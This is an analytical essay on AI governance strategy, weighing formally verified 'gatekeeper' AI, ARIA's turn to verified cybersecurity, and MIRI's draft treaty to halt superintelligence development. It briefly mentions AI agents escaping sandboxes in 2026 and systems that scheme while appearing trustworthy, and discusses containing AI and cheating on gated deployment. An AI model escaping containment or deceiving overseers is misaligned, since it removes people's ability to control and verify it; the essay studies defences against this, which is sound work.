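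A player that gates instead of racing gains about 0.15 if its rival gates too and loses about 0.19 if the rival races, so it should gate only if it is at least 57% sure that the rival will. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, gives a standard version of the stag hunt in which 50% is enough. In Dalrymple's version, a player that has no idea what its rival will do, and so gives both choices even odds, should race. The same player should gate if the ungated risk is about 53% or more.

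A rival's promise is more useful in a stag hunt, as the example of the two neighbours and the piano showed, but it still has to be believable. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast in January 2025, Dalrymple called this the "assurance dilemma", the problem of knowing whether others are following the same path. He said that if people can solve it, and if the safe path gives them much of the economic benefit, the race may turn out to be a stag hunt and everyone may decide to stay with gated systems for a while longer. He estimated this would be about 12 years for people who discount the future at about 5% a year.

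His model is consistent with that figure and would allow a higher one. He mentioned special-purpose systems covering 15% of the economy. With an income of 15% and a delay of 12 years, the game is a stag hunt in which each player must be 68% sure that the other will cooperate. At that income, the delay could be almost 17 years before cooperation failed. He also said the players could hold off for much longer with a lower discount rate, such as some people now use for climate change. With a discount rate of 1% a year and the thesis's original income of 16.9%, the limit would be about 90 years.

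On the podcast he said that rivals who expect 10% annual growth would not give up that option entirely, and that income from gated systems is what makes waiting viable. Income matters less than this in the model. At a 50% accident risk, players could cooperate for up to 13 years even if they earned nothing during the delay. Income mainly lowers the trust they need. With a ten-year delay, they need 70% confidence if the gated systems earn nothing and 57% if the systems earn 16.9%.

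At the point on Dalrymple's chart that represents beliefs after a successful programme, 13 years and 6%, the game is only just a stag hunt, and a player would have to be about 87% sure that its rival would gate before gating made sense. His headline conditions of exactly 15 years and 5% fall just short, because α is slightly under 49% and cooperation needs about 51%. Cooperation would require either a delay nearer 14 years or an income of nearly 9%, with the other figure unchanged.

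Guarantees could help provide assurance as well as safety. Dalrymple pointed out on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that a powerful system that is trustworthy looks the same from outside as one that is scheming. A proof lets other people tell that a given output is safe. Dalrymple's thesis describes the programme's modelling and checking tools as the platform for a "global assurance mechanism", through which several parties could verify certificates from each other's AI systems. This is one reason he wanted those tools to be free of a patchwork of patents and other proprietary rights. However, a certificate covers only the system it comes with, and a rival could present a verified system while running an ungated one elsewhere. Catching that requires ways of checking how the rival uses its computing power, which Dalrymple hopes special hardware will provide.

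Being able to check whether rivals keep their promises could change the game more than the danger of ungated AI does. In the model, each player chooses once, and a player who races against a gated rival keeps a 95% chance of winning. If the rival instead noticed at once and started racing too, with no ground lost, the player who broke away would get only the payoff from a race between equals, 0.55 × (1 − p). Staying gated gives 0.66, which is higher even if ungated AI carries no risk. The threat to race is also believable, because racing is the best reply to a racing rival unless the risk is above 93%. So if everyone could see a broken promise immediately, the model would support cooperation at any level of alignment difficulty. The effect weakens with every month that a rival can race unseen.

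### Rivals who disagree about the risk

In the model, both players put the accident risk at 50%. If one of them instead puts it at 20%, that player expects 0.79 from racing against a gated rival and 0.66 from gating. If the rival races, it expects 0.44 from racing and 0.11 from gating, so it races either way. If the cautious player knows its rival's estimate, it expects 0.28 from racing and 0.08 from gating, so it races too. One optimistic player is therefore enough to break the cooperation, even if its estimate of the risk is completely wrong.

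The optimist still prefers an agreement, since by its own estimate both players gating is worth 0.66 to it and a race between equals is worth 0.44. But it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so assurance alone won't make it keep a promise to gate. A penalty could, if it took away about 14% of the value of winning, which is the difference (before rounding) between the 0.79 it expects from racing while the other player gates and the 0.66 it expects if both gate. An agreement that includes an optimist therefore needs enforcement, while trust is enough between two cautious players.

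A player may also be unsure what its rival believes. A cautious player can tolerate up to a 43% chance that its rival is an optimist who will certainly race, provided that a cautious rival would certainly gate. But a cautious rival has the same doubts. On the podcast, Dalrymple described how these doubts build on each other. If you aren't confident that your opponent knows about the danger, you expect it to surge ahead because it believes the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If you think it doubts whether *you* know, you expect it to try to get there before you. He suggested that real people follow this reasoning for only about three levels, so public declarations that everyone takes the danger seriously might be enough.

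He thought that the leaders of the frontier laboratories already had this common knowledge, but that not all key decision-makers in the laboratories did, and certainly not all those in governments. This is a serious gap for the theory, because the thesis is about a global strategic landscape and a government can overrule a company that wants to wait. He hoped scientific evidence, such as a safe small-scale demonstration of an AI going wrong, would fill the gap.

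### More than two players

The thesis models only two players, while the earlier sections counted more than two. If a developer has four rivals and one defector is enough to start a race, it must be at least 57% sure that all four will gate. If it treats the rivals' choices as independent, it must be about 87% sure of each one, since 0.87⁴ is about 0.57. With eleven rivals, it must be about 95% sure of each.

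These figures use the payoffs of the two-player game, so the payoffs should be recalculated for five developers. Suppose that racing developers share a 95% chance of winning equally whenever anybody else gates, and that only the winner's system can cause an accident. A developer then gains less by joining a crowded race, because with four rivals its chance of winning is 20% instead of 50%. But if it expects most of the others to comply, the most likely failure is a single defector. That case is much like the two-player game, and the result is again about 87%.

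The four judgements may not be independent. If the rivals will either all gate or all race, for instance because they are waiting for the same treaty, the developer only needs to be 57% sure that the treaty will hold. This is a reason to prefer a single visible agreement to a series of separate promises.

In another respect, the model understates the case for gating. When both players race, Dalrymple counts a single 50% risk, although there are now two ungated systems and the section on universal adoption assumed that any one of them could cause the disaster. If each has its own independent 50% risk, the chance that neither fails is 25%, so each player's expected payoff from a race is only 0.14. Being the only one to gate is then a much smaller loss relative to racing, and the confidence a player needs falls from 57% to 28%. Above an ungated risk of about 65%, gating would be best whatever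 the rival did. This conflicts with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that players invest less in safety when the loser's system can also do harm. The results differ because in their model a state chooses how much performance to give up for a little more safety, while in Dalrymple's it can remove almost all of its own risk in one move.

### How far each number can move

Changing one number at a time, with the others at their thesis values, shows how far each can change before the result fails. The last column gives the point at which a player would do better to race when its rival gates.

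| Quantity | Value in the thesis | Cooperation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accident risk of an ungated system | 50% | below 34% |
| Accident risk of a gated system | 0.6% | above 24% |
| Length of the delay | 10 years | beyond 17 years |
| Income during the delay | 16.9% | never, if the delay is 10 years |
| Discount rate | 5.33% a year | above about 9.5% a year |
| Share kept by the loser when both gate | 99% | below 49% |

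Dalrymple gives no derivation for the 0.6% gated risk, which would be a demanding target for any single controller. A controller that acts every five minutes for ten years takes about a million steps, so to keep its total risk at 0.6% it would need an average risk per step of about 1 in 175 million, including the risk that the world model is wrong. But cooperation remains stable until the gated risk reaches 24%, or roughly 1 in 4 million per step, although the confidence each player needs rises to 69% if the gated risk is 10% and 88% if it is 20%. Critics who doubt that anyone can model the world well enough would therefore have to show that guarantees fail quite often to defeat this part of the argument. Rivals also have to believe in the guarantees, and a player who thinks that gates cut the risk only from 50% to 30% would rather race.

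The assumption about the delay is more fragile, since nobody can promise that the defences will be ready in ten years. Some uncertainty does no harm. An even chance of 5 or 15 years gives an α of 68%, slightly more than a certain ten years, because discounting makes the gain from finishing early larger than the loss from finishing late. A long tail does more harm, since an even chance of 10 or 30 years lowers α to about 50.4%, just short of the 50.5% that cooperation needs. Dalrymple thinks people currently expect a delay of thirty years.

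Players also learn as they wait. Suppose they start out believing that the job will take ten years, and after eight years their engineers report that it will take another twenty. Twenty years is beyond the 17-year limit, so racing becomes the better reply to a rival who still gates. Each player can foresee this and may race earlier to avoid being the one left waiting. Dalrymple's proposal on the podcast partly addresses this problem. Under it, the parties would agree that for a fixed number of years nobody will deploy a system without a commensurate level of safety, and then they would reconsider. With a fixed term, everyone knows when the agreement may change, but as that date approaches, each side has reason to prepare for the race that might follow.

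The discount rate depends on who is playing. A rate near the interest on safe government debt may suit a state. A private investor may want 10% a year for a risky investment, and at that rate α falls to 49%, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. So the same ten-year delay could be acceptable to a government but not to the shareholders of a company it relies on.

The model's most political assumption is how much the loser keeps. A player who loses to a gated rival keeps 99% of the winner's value, while one who loses to an ungated rival keeps 10%, so cooperation removes nearly all the fear of coming second. If the loser of a gated race kept less than about half of the winner's value, with everything else unchanged, each player would want to race. Dalrymple justifies the 99% by saying that a safe design, as he defines it, would be multilateralist. This makes benefit-sharing part of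 the definition and leaves open who would enforce it.

His plans for the programme show how hard that part would be. The accessible edition of the thesis proposes joint workshops, research visits and working groups "particularly with interested ATAS-exempt countries". ATAS is a British security check on foreign researchers in sensitive subjects, and the exempt countries are mostly allies, such as the United States and Japan, and do not include China. The most powerful part of the work was to stay secret inside one organisation in the UK, because the same techniques would also make AI easier to misuse. These are sensible precautions that a government would expect. But the game has a good equilibrium only if each player believes that it will share in the results if the other succeeds first, and China, which had the most reason to doubt this, was outside the arrangements meant to build that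 trust.

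## The view that verified systems protect people even if rivals never adopt them

In the game described above, a player should not commit itself until it is fairly sure what the others will do. A water company can keep intruders out of its pumping stations without knowing what others will do. If it installs control software that provably ignores every command from an unauthorised sender, the software will ignore commands from a teenager, a foreign intelligence service and an AI that a reckless developer released without a gatekeeper, so the company doesn't need a promise from any of them.

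The proofs discussed so far apply to the dangerous AI itself, so they protect people only from that AI. Proofs could instead cover the things a dangerous AI would attack, such as software, chips, power grids and laboratory equipment. Supporters argue that each verified system makes its owner safer as soon as it is installed, even without a treaty. Their argument doesn't depend on alignment being hard either, because criminals and hostile states attack water companies whether or not AI obeys its developers.

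For the five developers in the earlier table, if hardened infrastructure stopped half of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, each ungated system's risk would fall from 10% to 5% and the overall risk from 41% to 23%. That is better than persuading two of the five developers to use gatekeepers (28%) but not quite as good as persuading three (20%). If each ungated system carried a 50% risk, the same hardening would lower the overall risk from 97% to 76%, again about what three gatekeepers would achieve. The figure of half is invented, though, and most of the disagreement is about whether hardening could stop anything like that share.

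### Why a proof could favour the defender

Attackers currently have the easier job. According to ARIA's cybersecurity call for proposals (May 2026), an attacker can succeed with a single chain of flaws, whereas the people defending a system have to protect every way in. AI has made it easier to find the vulnerabilities that form such a chain. The call cites Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview, which found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one of the most carefully secured operating systems.

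Defenders can use the same models to find vulnerabilities in their own code. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilot projects helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in British government systems. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, supports this work but calls it a game of cat and mouse. Better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, but only defenders then have to install fixes on old machines that must keep running. Each patch also fixes one vulnerability without showing how many remain.

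ARIA's argument for proof starts by narrowing the problem to what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. The attacker succeeds by finding an input that makes a program do something its designers never intended. If the designers specify everything the program may do, and prove that it never does anything else, no such input exists. Unlike most defences, a proof doesn't get weaker as the attacker gets cleverer. Even a superintelligent attacker can't find a counterexample to a true theorem, so it can only look for places where the theorem doesn't describe the real machine.

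Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall, which he described in an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to link their sites with dedicated wires, but many of those links now cross the public internet. A verified firewall would secure each link from end to end. It suits the method because it does one simple job, so its specification can be short. Operators may also be able to keep their old equipment and add the firewall in front of it.

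### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA originally divided its programme into tools for modelling and proof, machine learning, and applications. It planned to give £18m for the machine learning part to a non-profit that would develop AI to produce verified systems. Shortly before the funding deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose nobody. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities, supported this impression. He now thought commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. ARIA's chief technology officer raised the possibility of stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA published its account of the decision in November 2025.

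A second change followed in early 2026. ARIA had planned to put AI in charge of physical systems such as energy networks, with quantitative guarantees, to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chatbot. It dropped the next funding round for that work, let the existing projects finish and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA says on its programme page that rapid AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful uses.) This concedes a good deal to the critics, because a gatekeeper can't contain a dangerous capability that anyone can already obtain without one.

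Dalrymple moved to an advisory role around the same time, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director. In her revised thesis, she justifies the new plan by citing the pace of AI and arguing that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". She made society's resilience the goal and moved the £18m into the tools, which are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write software and models together with machine-checkable proofs. The programme ends in late 2027.

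Under Dalrymple's plan, rivals were to wait about ten years for verified defences. Ammann's programme tries to build those defences while nobody holds back, so it needs no treaty but loses the ten years. Her judgement about consensus is a forecast and doesn't show that agreement was impossible, but it carries some weight because she has good reason to defend the original plan.

ARIA's May 2026 call offered £20m for three to six teams to build verified security software and for one independent red team to attack it. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks to build and prove a component, one for the red team to try to break it, and one to choose a harder target. The teams must publish their specifications and proofs. ARIA backed eight projects with £22m, an average of £2.75m each, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call set a start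 date of 1 September 2026, which put the first red-team attacks in mid-October, and the programme page lists no results so far. ARIA's funding page shows the call still open, with reviews every quarter.

### What HACMS and seL4 showed

The main evidence that any of this can work comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme that DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams built formally verified control software for real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Expert red teams then tried to break in and, according to Ammann, failed. One of the verified components was seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) that keeps the other programs on a computer separate. If seL4 works as intended, an attacker who takes over one program can't use it to reach the rest.

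This is good evidence that people can build verified software for a working machine and that skilled attackers may then fail. It is stronger evidence than a laboratory proof because the attackers could look for anything the theorem had missed. But the accounts of it here come mostly from ARIA, whose chief executive since early 2026, Kathleen Fisher, led HACMS at DARPA, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*. The attackers were also human, and worked years before AI could find flaws at today's speed.

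The bigger limit is that the HACMS proofs were meant to eliminate exploitable software bugs, which required an accurate model of how a processor runs code. Proofs about the AI controller for an electricity grid from the first section would also need a model of weather, demand and failing equipment. HACMS offers little reason to think anyone can write that model well enough. It also did not test an organisation with thousands of employees, passwords and outside suppliers.

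The other problem was the labor required. The seL4 team needed about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, verifying a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and essential services run on many millions of lines. A proof about source code also doesn't cover the compiler or the chip. A compiler can introduce a flaw when it translates correct source code into machine instructions, and the manuals that define what a chip does are often ambiguous. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, took another six person-years.

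AI could change these costs by taking over the slow search for proofs. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, in which off-the-shelf language models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. But the models were given the specifications, which people still find hard to write for real systems. Ammann's own example shows how a specification can fall short. A team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library in almost every computer, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The result is impressive, but the theorem covers only files that the program itself compressed, and an attacker would send a corrupt file.

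Attempts to verify deployed code are still small. Galois' *High Voltage* describes the company's project with Math, Inc. to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program for encrypted connections that many industrial systems use. The research institute RAND provided funding. At seL4's pace the work would take three and a half person-years, but the two companies hope to do it in days or weeks. They promise either a proof or a detailed record of where the tools failed. Either would be better evidence about the new method than the benchmark is.

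### Omohundro's argument and the DNA synthesiser

Steve Omohundro, who proposed provably safe systems with Tegmark in 2023, reaches the same conclusion because he worries that controlling computing power may not be enough. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), he argued that the problem would be simpler if dangerous AI needed a trillion-dollar data centre, because governments could regulate the data centres. But he thought recent results, including R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Microsoft's work on small models that reason well about mathematics, suggested that even a model on a mobile phone might be able to cause harm. Since nobody can inspect every phone, he concluded that people must make the infrastructure itself trustworthy, so that a powerful AI can't subvert it, wherever the AI runs.

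The premise is less certain than the conclusion implies. A small model can be good at mathematics without being able to shut down a power grid, and a large data centre can still run far more copies of an AI than a phone can. But the argument requires only a real possibility that limits on computing power will fail. Someone who thinks there is even a 20% chance of that has a reason to want hardened infrastructure as well as limits.

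Omohundro's example is a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order. He wrote that such machines currently let anybody synthesise anything, so an AI that designed a dangerous virus would need only somebody willing to press the button, or access to the machine's controls. In his proposal, a biosafety board draws up a whitelist of permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper inside the machine refuses any order that isn't on it. The software has to establish only whether a sequence is on the list, not whether it would hurt anyone, which makes the theorem easy to state.

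Andrew Dickson argued in an essay on the limits of formal verification that nobody could predict how dangerous a virus is without simulating a whole human body. Ammann replies in her post that a check can be cautious without being exact. It could compare every protein in a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and clear the virus only if none of the virus's proteins could help it get inside. This would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and she admits that it is beyond current abilities. Omohundro's whitelist is easier because it avoids the biology altogether and leaves the hard decisions to the board. It would delay researchers, since many of them need sequences that nobody has made before.

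The harder problem with the whitelist is that it mainly protects people other than the buyer. A water company that installs a firewall makes itself safer, but a laboratory that buys a synthesiser with a whitelist gets a more restrictive machine, while everybody else gets the safety. An owner could also open the machine and disconnect the checker, and Omohundro accepts that preventing this takes a separate proof about the physical device. So in biology, protection still depends on adoption, now by manufacturers and laboratories instead of AI developers. Regulating those within one country is easier for a government than securing a global treaty, but the same AI can look for a machine in another country.

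### When the attacker moves to the unprotected part

Partial protection has a similar weakness in software. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ungated AI wants to cut off a town's water. It can attack the internet link between the control room and the pumps (40% chance of success), trick an employee into giving it access (30%), or hide malicious code in a supplier's software update (20%). A verified firewall reduces the first figure to practically zero. The table gives the chance that the attack succeeds, assuming the three routes are independent.

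| What the company has secured | The attacker gets one attempt | The attacker can try all three routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 66% |
| The internet link | 30% | 44% |
| The employees | 40% | 52% |
| The link and the employees | 20% | 20% |

An attacker with one attempt takes the best route still open. The firewall closes a route that worked 40% of the time, but the attacker then turns to the employees, a route that works 30% of the time, so the risk falls by only 10 points. Securing the employees while leaving the link open wouldn't reduce the risk, because such an attacker would use the link anyway. The attacker gives up only when every remaining route costs more than the chance of success is worth. If cutting off the water is worth £10m to whoever directs the AI, a 30% chance of doing it is worth £3m, and writing a deceptive email costs almost nothing.

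ARIA's call excludes social engineering (tricking people), misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as a device's power use revealing its secrets. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so perfect software would leave 60–70% of the cost in place even if no attacker changed tactics. ARIA replies that defenders could then spend their limited resources on the other routes. That is reasonable, but the gatekeeper approach has little to offer there. Ammann writes that it suits problems that people understand scientifically, but is poorly suited to natural language and the behaviour of individuals.

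The result looks better if the concern is a national catastrophe rather than one town losing its water. Suppose a hundred water companies use the same unverified software for their links. One flaw opens all of them, so the attacker has a 40% chance of cutting off the whole country. Once all hundred have the firewall, the attacker must deceive somebody at each company. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, about 30 companies will fail, and the chance of losing 60 or more is below one in a hundred million. The average loss falls only from 40 companies to 30, but the risk of a national disaster nearly disappears.

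Independence matters a great deal because an AI can send the same deception to all hundred companies, and a habit they share could let it into most of them. Even so, the calculation shows that a proof is most useful in software that very many organisations share, because such software can fail everywhere at once. For example, governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The benefit also grows in proportion to adoption. If only fifty of the hundred companies install the firewall, one flaw in the old software can reach at most the other fifty by that route. The benefit of gatekeepers on AI developers doesn't grow so evenly if alignment is hard, as the table of five developers showed.

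### Whether better security is AI safety

Some critics accept all of this but deny that it has much to do with AI safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that drafted the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, commented on Ammann's post that fixing the sorry state of software security would be great, "but it's not really an AI safety agenda", though it could be part of one. His wider complaint is that advocates discuss narrow, well-understood systems when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI when arguing that they are important. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification but that many papers exaggerate what it can do.

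He is right about the evidence. HACMS doesn't show that an AI that talks to people can be contained, and a verified firewall doesn't make any AI better behaved. ARIA partly answers the complaint in its new plan by claiming less. Its arguments for feasibility and importance are now both about critical software under attack.

Security also affects how many dangerous systems there are. Another commenter on the post pointed out that a careful developer could build a powerful and reasonably well-aligned AI, intending to use it to slow everyone else down, and then lose a copy to a hostile state. ARIA lists protection of model weights among its targets. Better security keeps down the number of ungated systems, as one more careful developer would.

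Verified software can also contain an AI. Developers test agents inside sandboxes, sealed computing environments made of ordinary software, and in 2026 some agents escaped from them. A formally verified sandbox would be close to guaranteed-safe AI in the original sense, but narrower, because it would limit what the AI can reach and not what it does with the access it has. A developer would benefit from such a sandbox whether or not its rivals use one, but the sandbox would protect the public only from that developer's AI. The objection that everyone must adopt verified systems therefore still applies to this use of verified software, though not to the others.

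Ammann's post limits the approach to AI that can't discover and exploit new physical principles, and that limit applies to all of these defences. An AI that can do so might attack a machine through some effect that the model of the machine leaves out, and the proof would still be true but wouldn't prevent the attack. Within that limit, the defences should hold against much more capable attackers than today's, as long as somebody has installed them.

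### How long deployment would take

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the blog A Strange Attractor, lists three barriers: suitable tools may not exist, they may cost too much, and organisations may not adopt the verified code. According to the essay, AI should reduce the cost, but organisational inertia may last for some time. Ammann's argument against patching relies on the same inertia, since operators of essential services wait for maintenance windows and can't easily switch old systems off. Those operators would be just as slow to install a verified replacement, but they would install it only once for each kind of flaw it rules out, while patches keep coming. Any change to the software requires a new proof, but AI speeds up that part of the work.

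ARIA has planned for adoption as far as a research agency can, but its measures don't oblige operators such as water companies to install anything. It prefers components that operators can add to existing systems, judges teams on their plans for getting their work used, and may take back commercial rights or require open publication if a team does nothing with its work within a year of finishing.

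If open-weight models stay about four months behind the frontier, few operators could replace their control software before anyone could download a model with a newly dangerous skill. The verified components would therefore have to be ready, and already running in many places, before the attack that justifies them. But the programme's funding ends in late 2027, and Ammann expects the most important applications to come after that, from people outside it. Operators would have to pay for the components because of ordinary crime and espionage, which at least gives them a reason to start now.

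## The view that a world able to agree on this should halt development instead

Verified defences help only if operators install them before an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, doubts that defenders could stay ahead for long. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect superhuman AI to lead to at least one catastrophically dangerous technology that is too difficult to defend against. They have drafted a treaty under which states would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

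The proposal to halt development challenges guaranteed-safe AI because both plans need much the same power over rivals. A treaty that could make every developer use a gatekeeper could probably also stop every developer from building an AI that needs one. MIRI thinks a halt is safer because nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. Supporters of gatekeepers then face a dilemma, because a world that can coordinate doesn't need gatekeepers when it can halt instead, and in a world that can't coordinate, somebody will run an AI without one.

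### Alchemists and committees

A milder plan would have states pool their work in one careful international project. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects this by comparing AI researchers to alchemists, who could not turn lead into gold however well they cooperated. Cooperation removes the pressure to hurry, but it doesn't supply the missing knowledge. The project would also need a ban on development everywhere else to have enough time, so it would take as much coordination as a halt.

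The comparison with the alchemists only partly fits gatekeepers. Dalrymple doesn't expect cooperation to reveal how to align a superintelligence, and his method is meant to work without aligning it. His supporters resemble the alchemists only if nobody can write a good enough world model, or if nobody can keep a powerful AI contained while it works. Either is possible, and a halt doesn't require solving those problems.

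If Anyone Builds It also raises a worry about the people in charge, since the project's director might have to refuse thousands of tempting proposals over several decades. Before the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, three earlier attempts at the same safety test had been unsuccessful, and another cancellation would have been embarrassing. That same year, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on its fatal flight after three delays. The fear is that people would likewise go ahead with an AI that had failed a safety test three times. The writers admit that they know less about institutions than about AI.

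This pressure should affect a proof checker less than a committee, because the checker gives the same result on the fourth attempt as on the first. But people write the specification, so a committee that wanted to approve a system could raise the permitted risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 without changing the checker.

### What the draft agreement requires

The draft has fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and a technical body would run the inspections. The draft sets training limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and measures chips against NVIDIA's H100 AI processor.

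| Subject | Terms of the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP. Above 10²², developers must report the run, use approved methods and get written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Existing chips | States have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored facilities |
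| New chips | Inspectors track them from the factory to a monitored facility, and non-members normally can't buy them |
| Research | Limits on work towards stronger general AI, cheaper training, better AI chips, or ways to evade the rules |
| Suspected cheating | Up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, then cyber or military action as a last resort |
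| Length | Unlimited, with a review every three years and 12 months' notice to leave |

The agreement would leave existing AI running but ban new training at a scale that many developers have already passed. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous. They describe many of the draft's numbers as best guesses and expect many to need further study.

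The limits on chips and training mostly fit together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. At half their top speed they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner who hid them couldn't easily train a banned model. But they would reach the 10²³ limit on further training in about ten weeks, so an owner could download an open-weight model and break that rule on hardware that nobody inspects. Lowering the cluster limit to eight chips, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible revision, would only double the time. Small clusters are also the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably track data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100.

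They include the limits on research reluctantly. According to an estimate they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ does now, and sixteen chips could complete it in a week. To detect forbidden research, the coalition would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. By the draft's estimate, the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Monitoring that number of people is imaginable, but a few people working on a new method with ordinary computers could escape notice.

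The draft would also let either the United States or China block a short-notice inspection of its own territory, because such inspections need the Executive Council's consensus and those two countries are at first its only members. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which both would be expected to use under the draft, and on the threat of sanctions or force.

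An agreement to halt development would have to work better than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and usually gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, so their treaty would have to prevent every such failure for "potentially decades". They write that a halt of five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

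### Whether coordination makes gatekeepers unnecessary

To coordinate, states must be able to enforce a rule and also want it. The first half of the dilemma is convincing on enforcement. Bayesian Investor's *Provably Safe AI* (2023) points out that Tegmark and Omohundro's plan requires control over all hardware powerful enough to run advanced AI. States with that much control could also prevent large training runs.

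Countries may be less willing to agree to a halt than to gated development, because a halt gives up more. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed halt would give up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. Gated systems would earn money in the meantime, so each side would have less to gain by breaking the agreement.

Dalrymple's ARIA model gives a rough idea of the difference. Players who put the risk from ungated AI at 50% would accept up to 13 years without income. They would accept 30 only if they put the risk above about 79%, or if they earned about 37% of what unconstrained AI would have earned. Most governments would find waiting less bad than the model assumes, and the model leaves out sanctions and force, on which MIRI's plan partly relies. Even in this model, a player who shared MIRI's view that catastrophe is the most likely outcome could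 be justified in accepting a long halt, but one who put the risk at 10% would race. Scher and colleagues think 10% should be enough to persuade governments, which is true only if governments value the years of waiting much more than Dalrymple's players do.

A halt would still leave some income from AI. The draft allows people to keep using existing models, encourages specialised work such as drug discovery, and lets the technical body exempt projects such as self-driving cars from the training limits. Dalrymple's gated systems would be special-purpose too. Gatekeepers would therefore add only the extra value of systems designed by an AI more powerful than the halt would allow, and nobody has a good estimate of that value.

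Gatekeepers also make cheating quicker. Under a halt, a cheater has to gather thousands of chips and train a dangerous model before using it, which gives others time to notice. Under universal gatekeeping, every capable developer already has such a model in a sealed environment. A developer could cheat by running a copy outside that environment, and a thief could do the same. The income weakens the motive to cheat, but the shorter warning makes it harder for rivals to respond in time, and in Dalrymple's game cheating is pointless only because rivals respond quickly.

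### Whether gatekeepers are useless without coordination

A halt, like gatekeepers, would depend on international coordination. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimate that if the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A lack of coordination is therefore no reason to prefer a halt to gatekeepers.

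Partial coordination may still be enough for some uses. A two-year delay is more useful if people spend it installing verified firewalls and control systems, which would keep working if the agreement collapsed. MIRI's path to a treaty begins with limited steps. In the first stage, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks and election systems. Verified software would support this promise by making attacks less likely to succeed, so each country would be less tempted to attack and less dependent on the other's word.

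MIRI also wants states to strengthen critical infrastructure during the halt, and disputes only whether this would be enough without a halt. Scher and colleagues accept that defenders may eventually be able to harden all critical software, but they expect AI to be able to attack it before then, and they doubt that any such defence would stop biological weapons. Guarantees alone are not enough against a superintelligence that someone releases, but they may protect people quite well against the weaker systems that will probably come first.

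### How a halt could end

A halt needs criteria for when it should end. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions: a research field with years of success on alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. Such a project would resemble MAGIC, a proposal for a single multinational AI consortium.

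The first condition conflicts with another part of their argument. They expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of ability, where humanity couldn't recover from a failure. Years of success with weaker models would then be little evidence that the methods work at those levels. Researchers couldn't get the missing evidence by experiment either, because the treaty would forbid the experiment.

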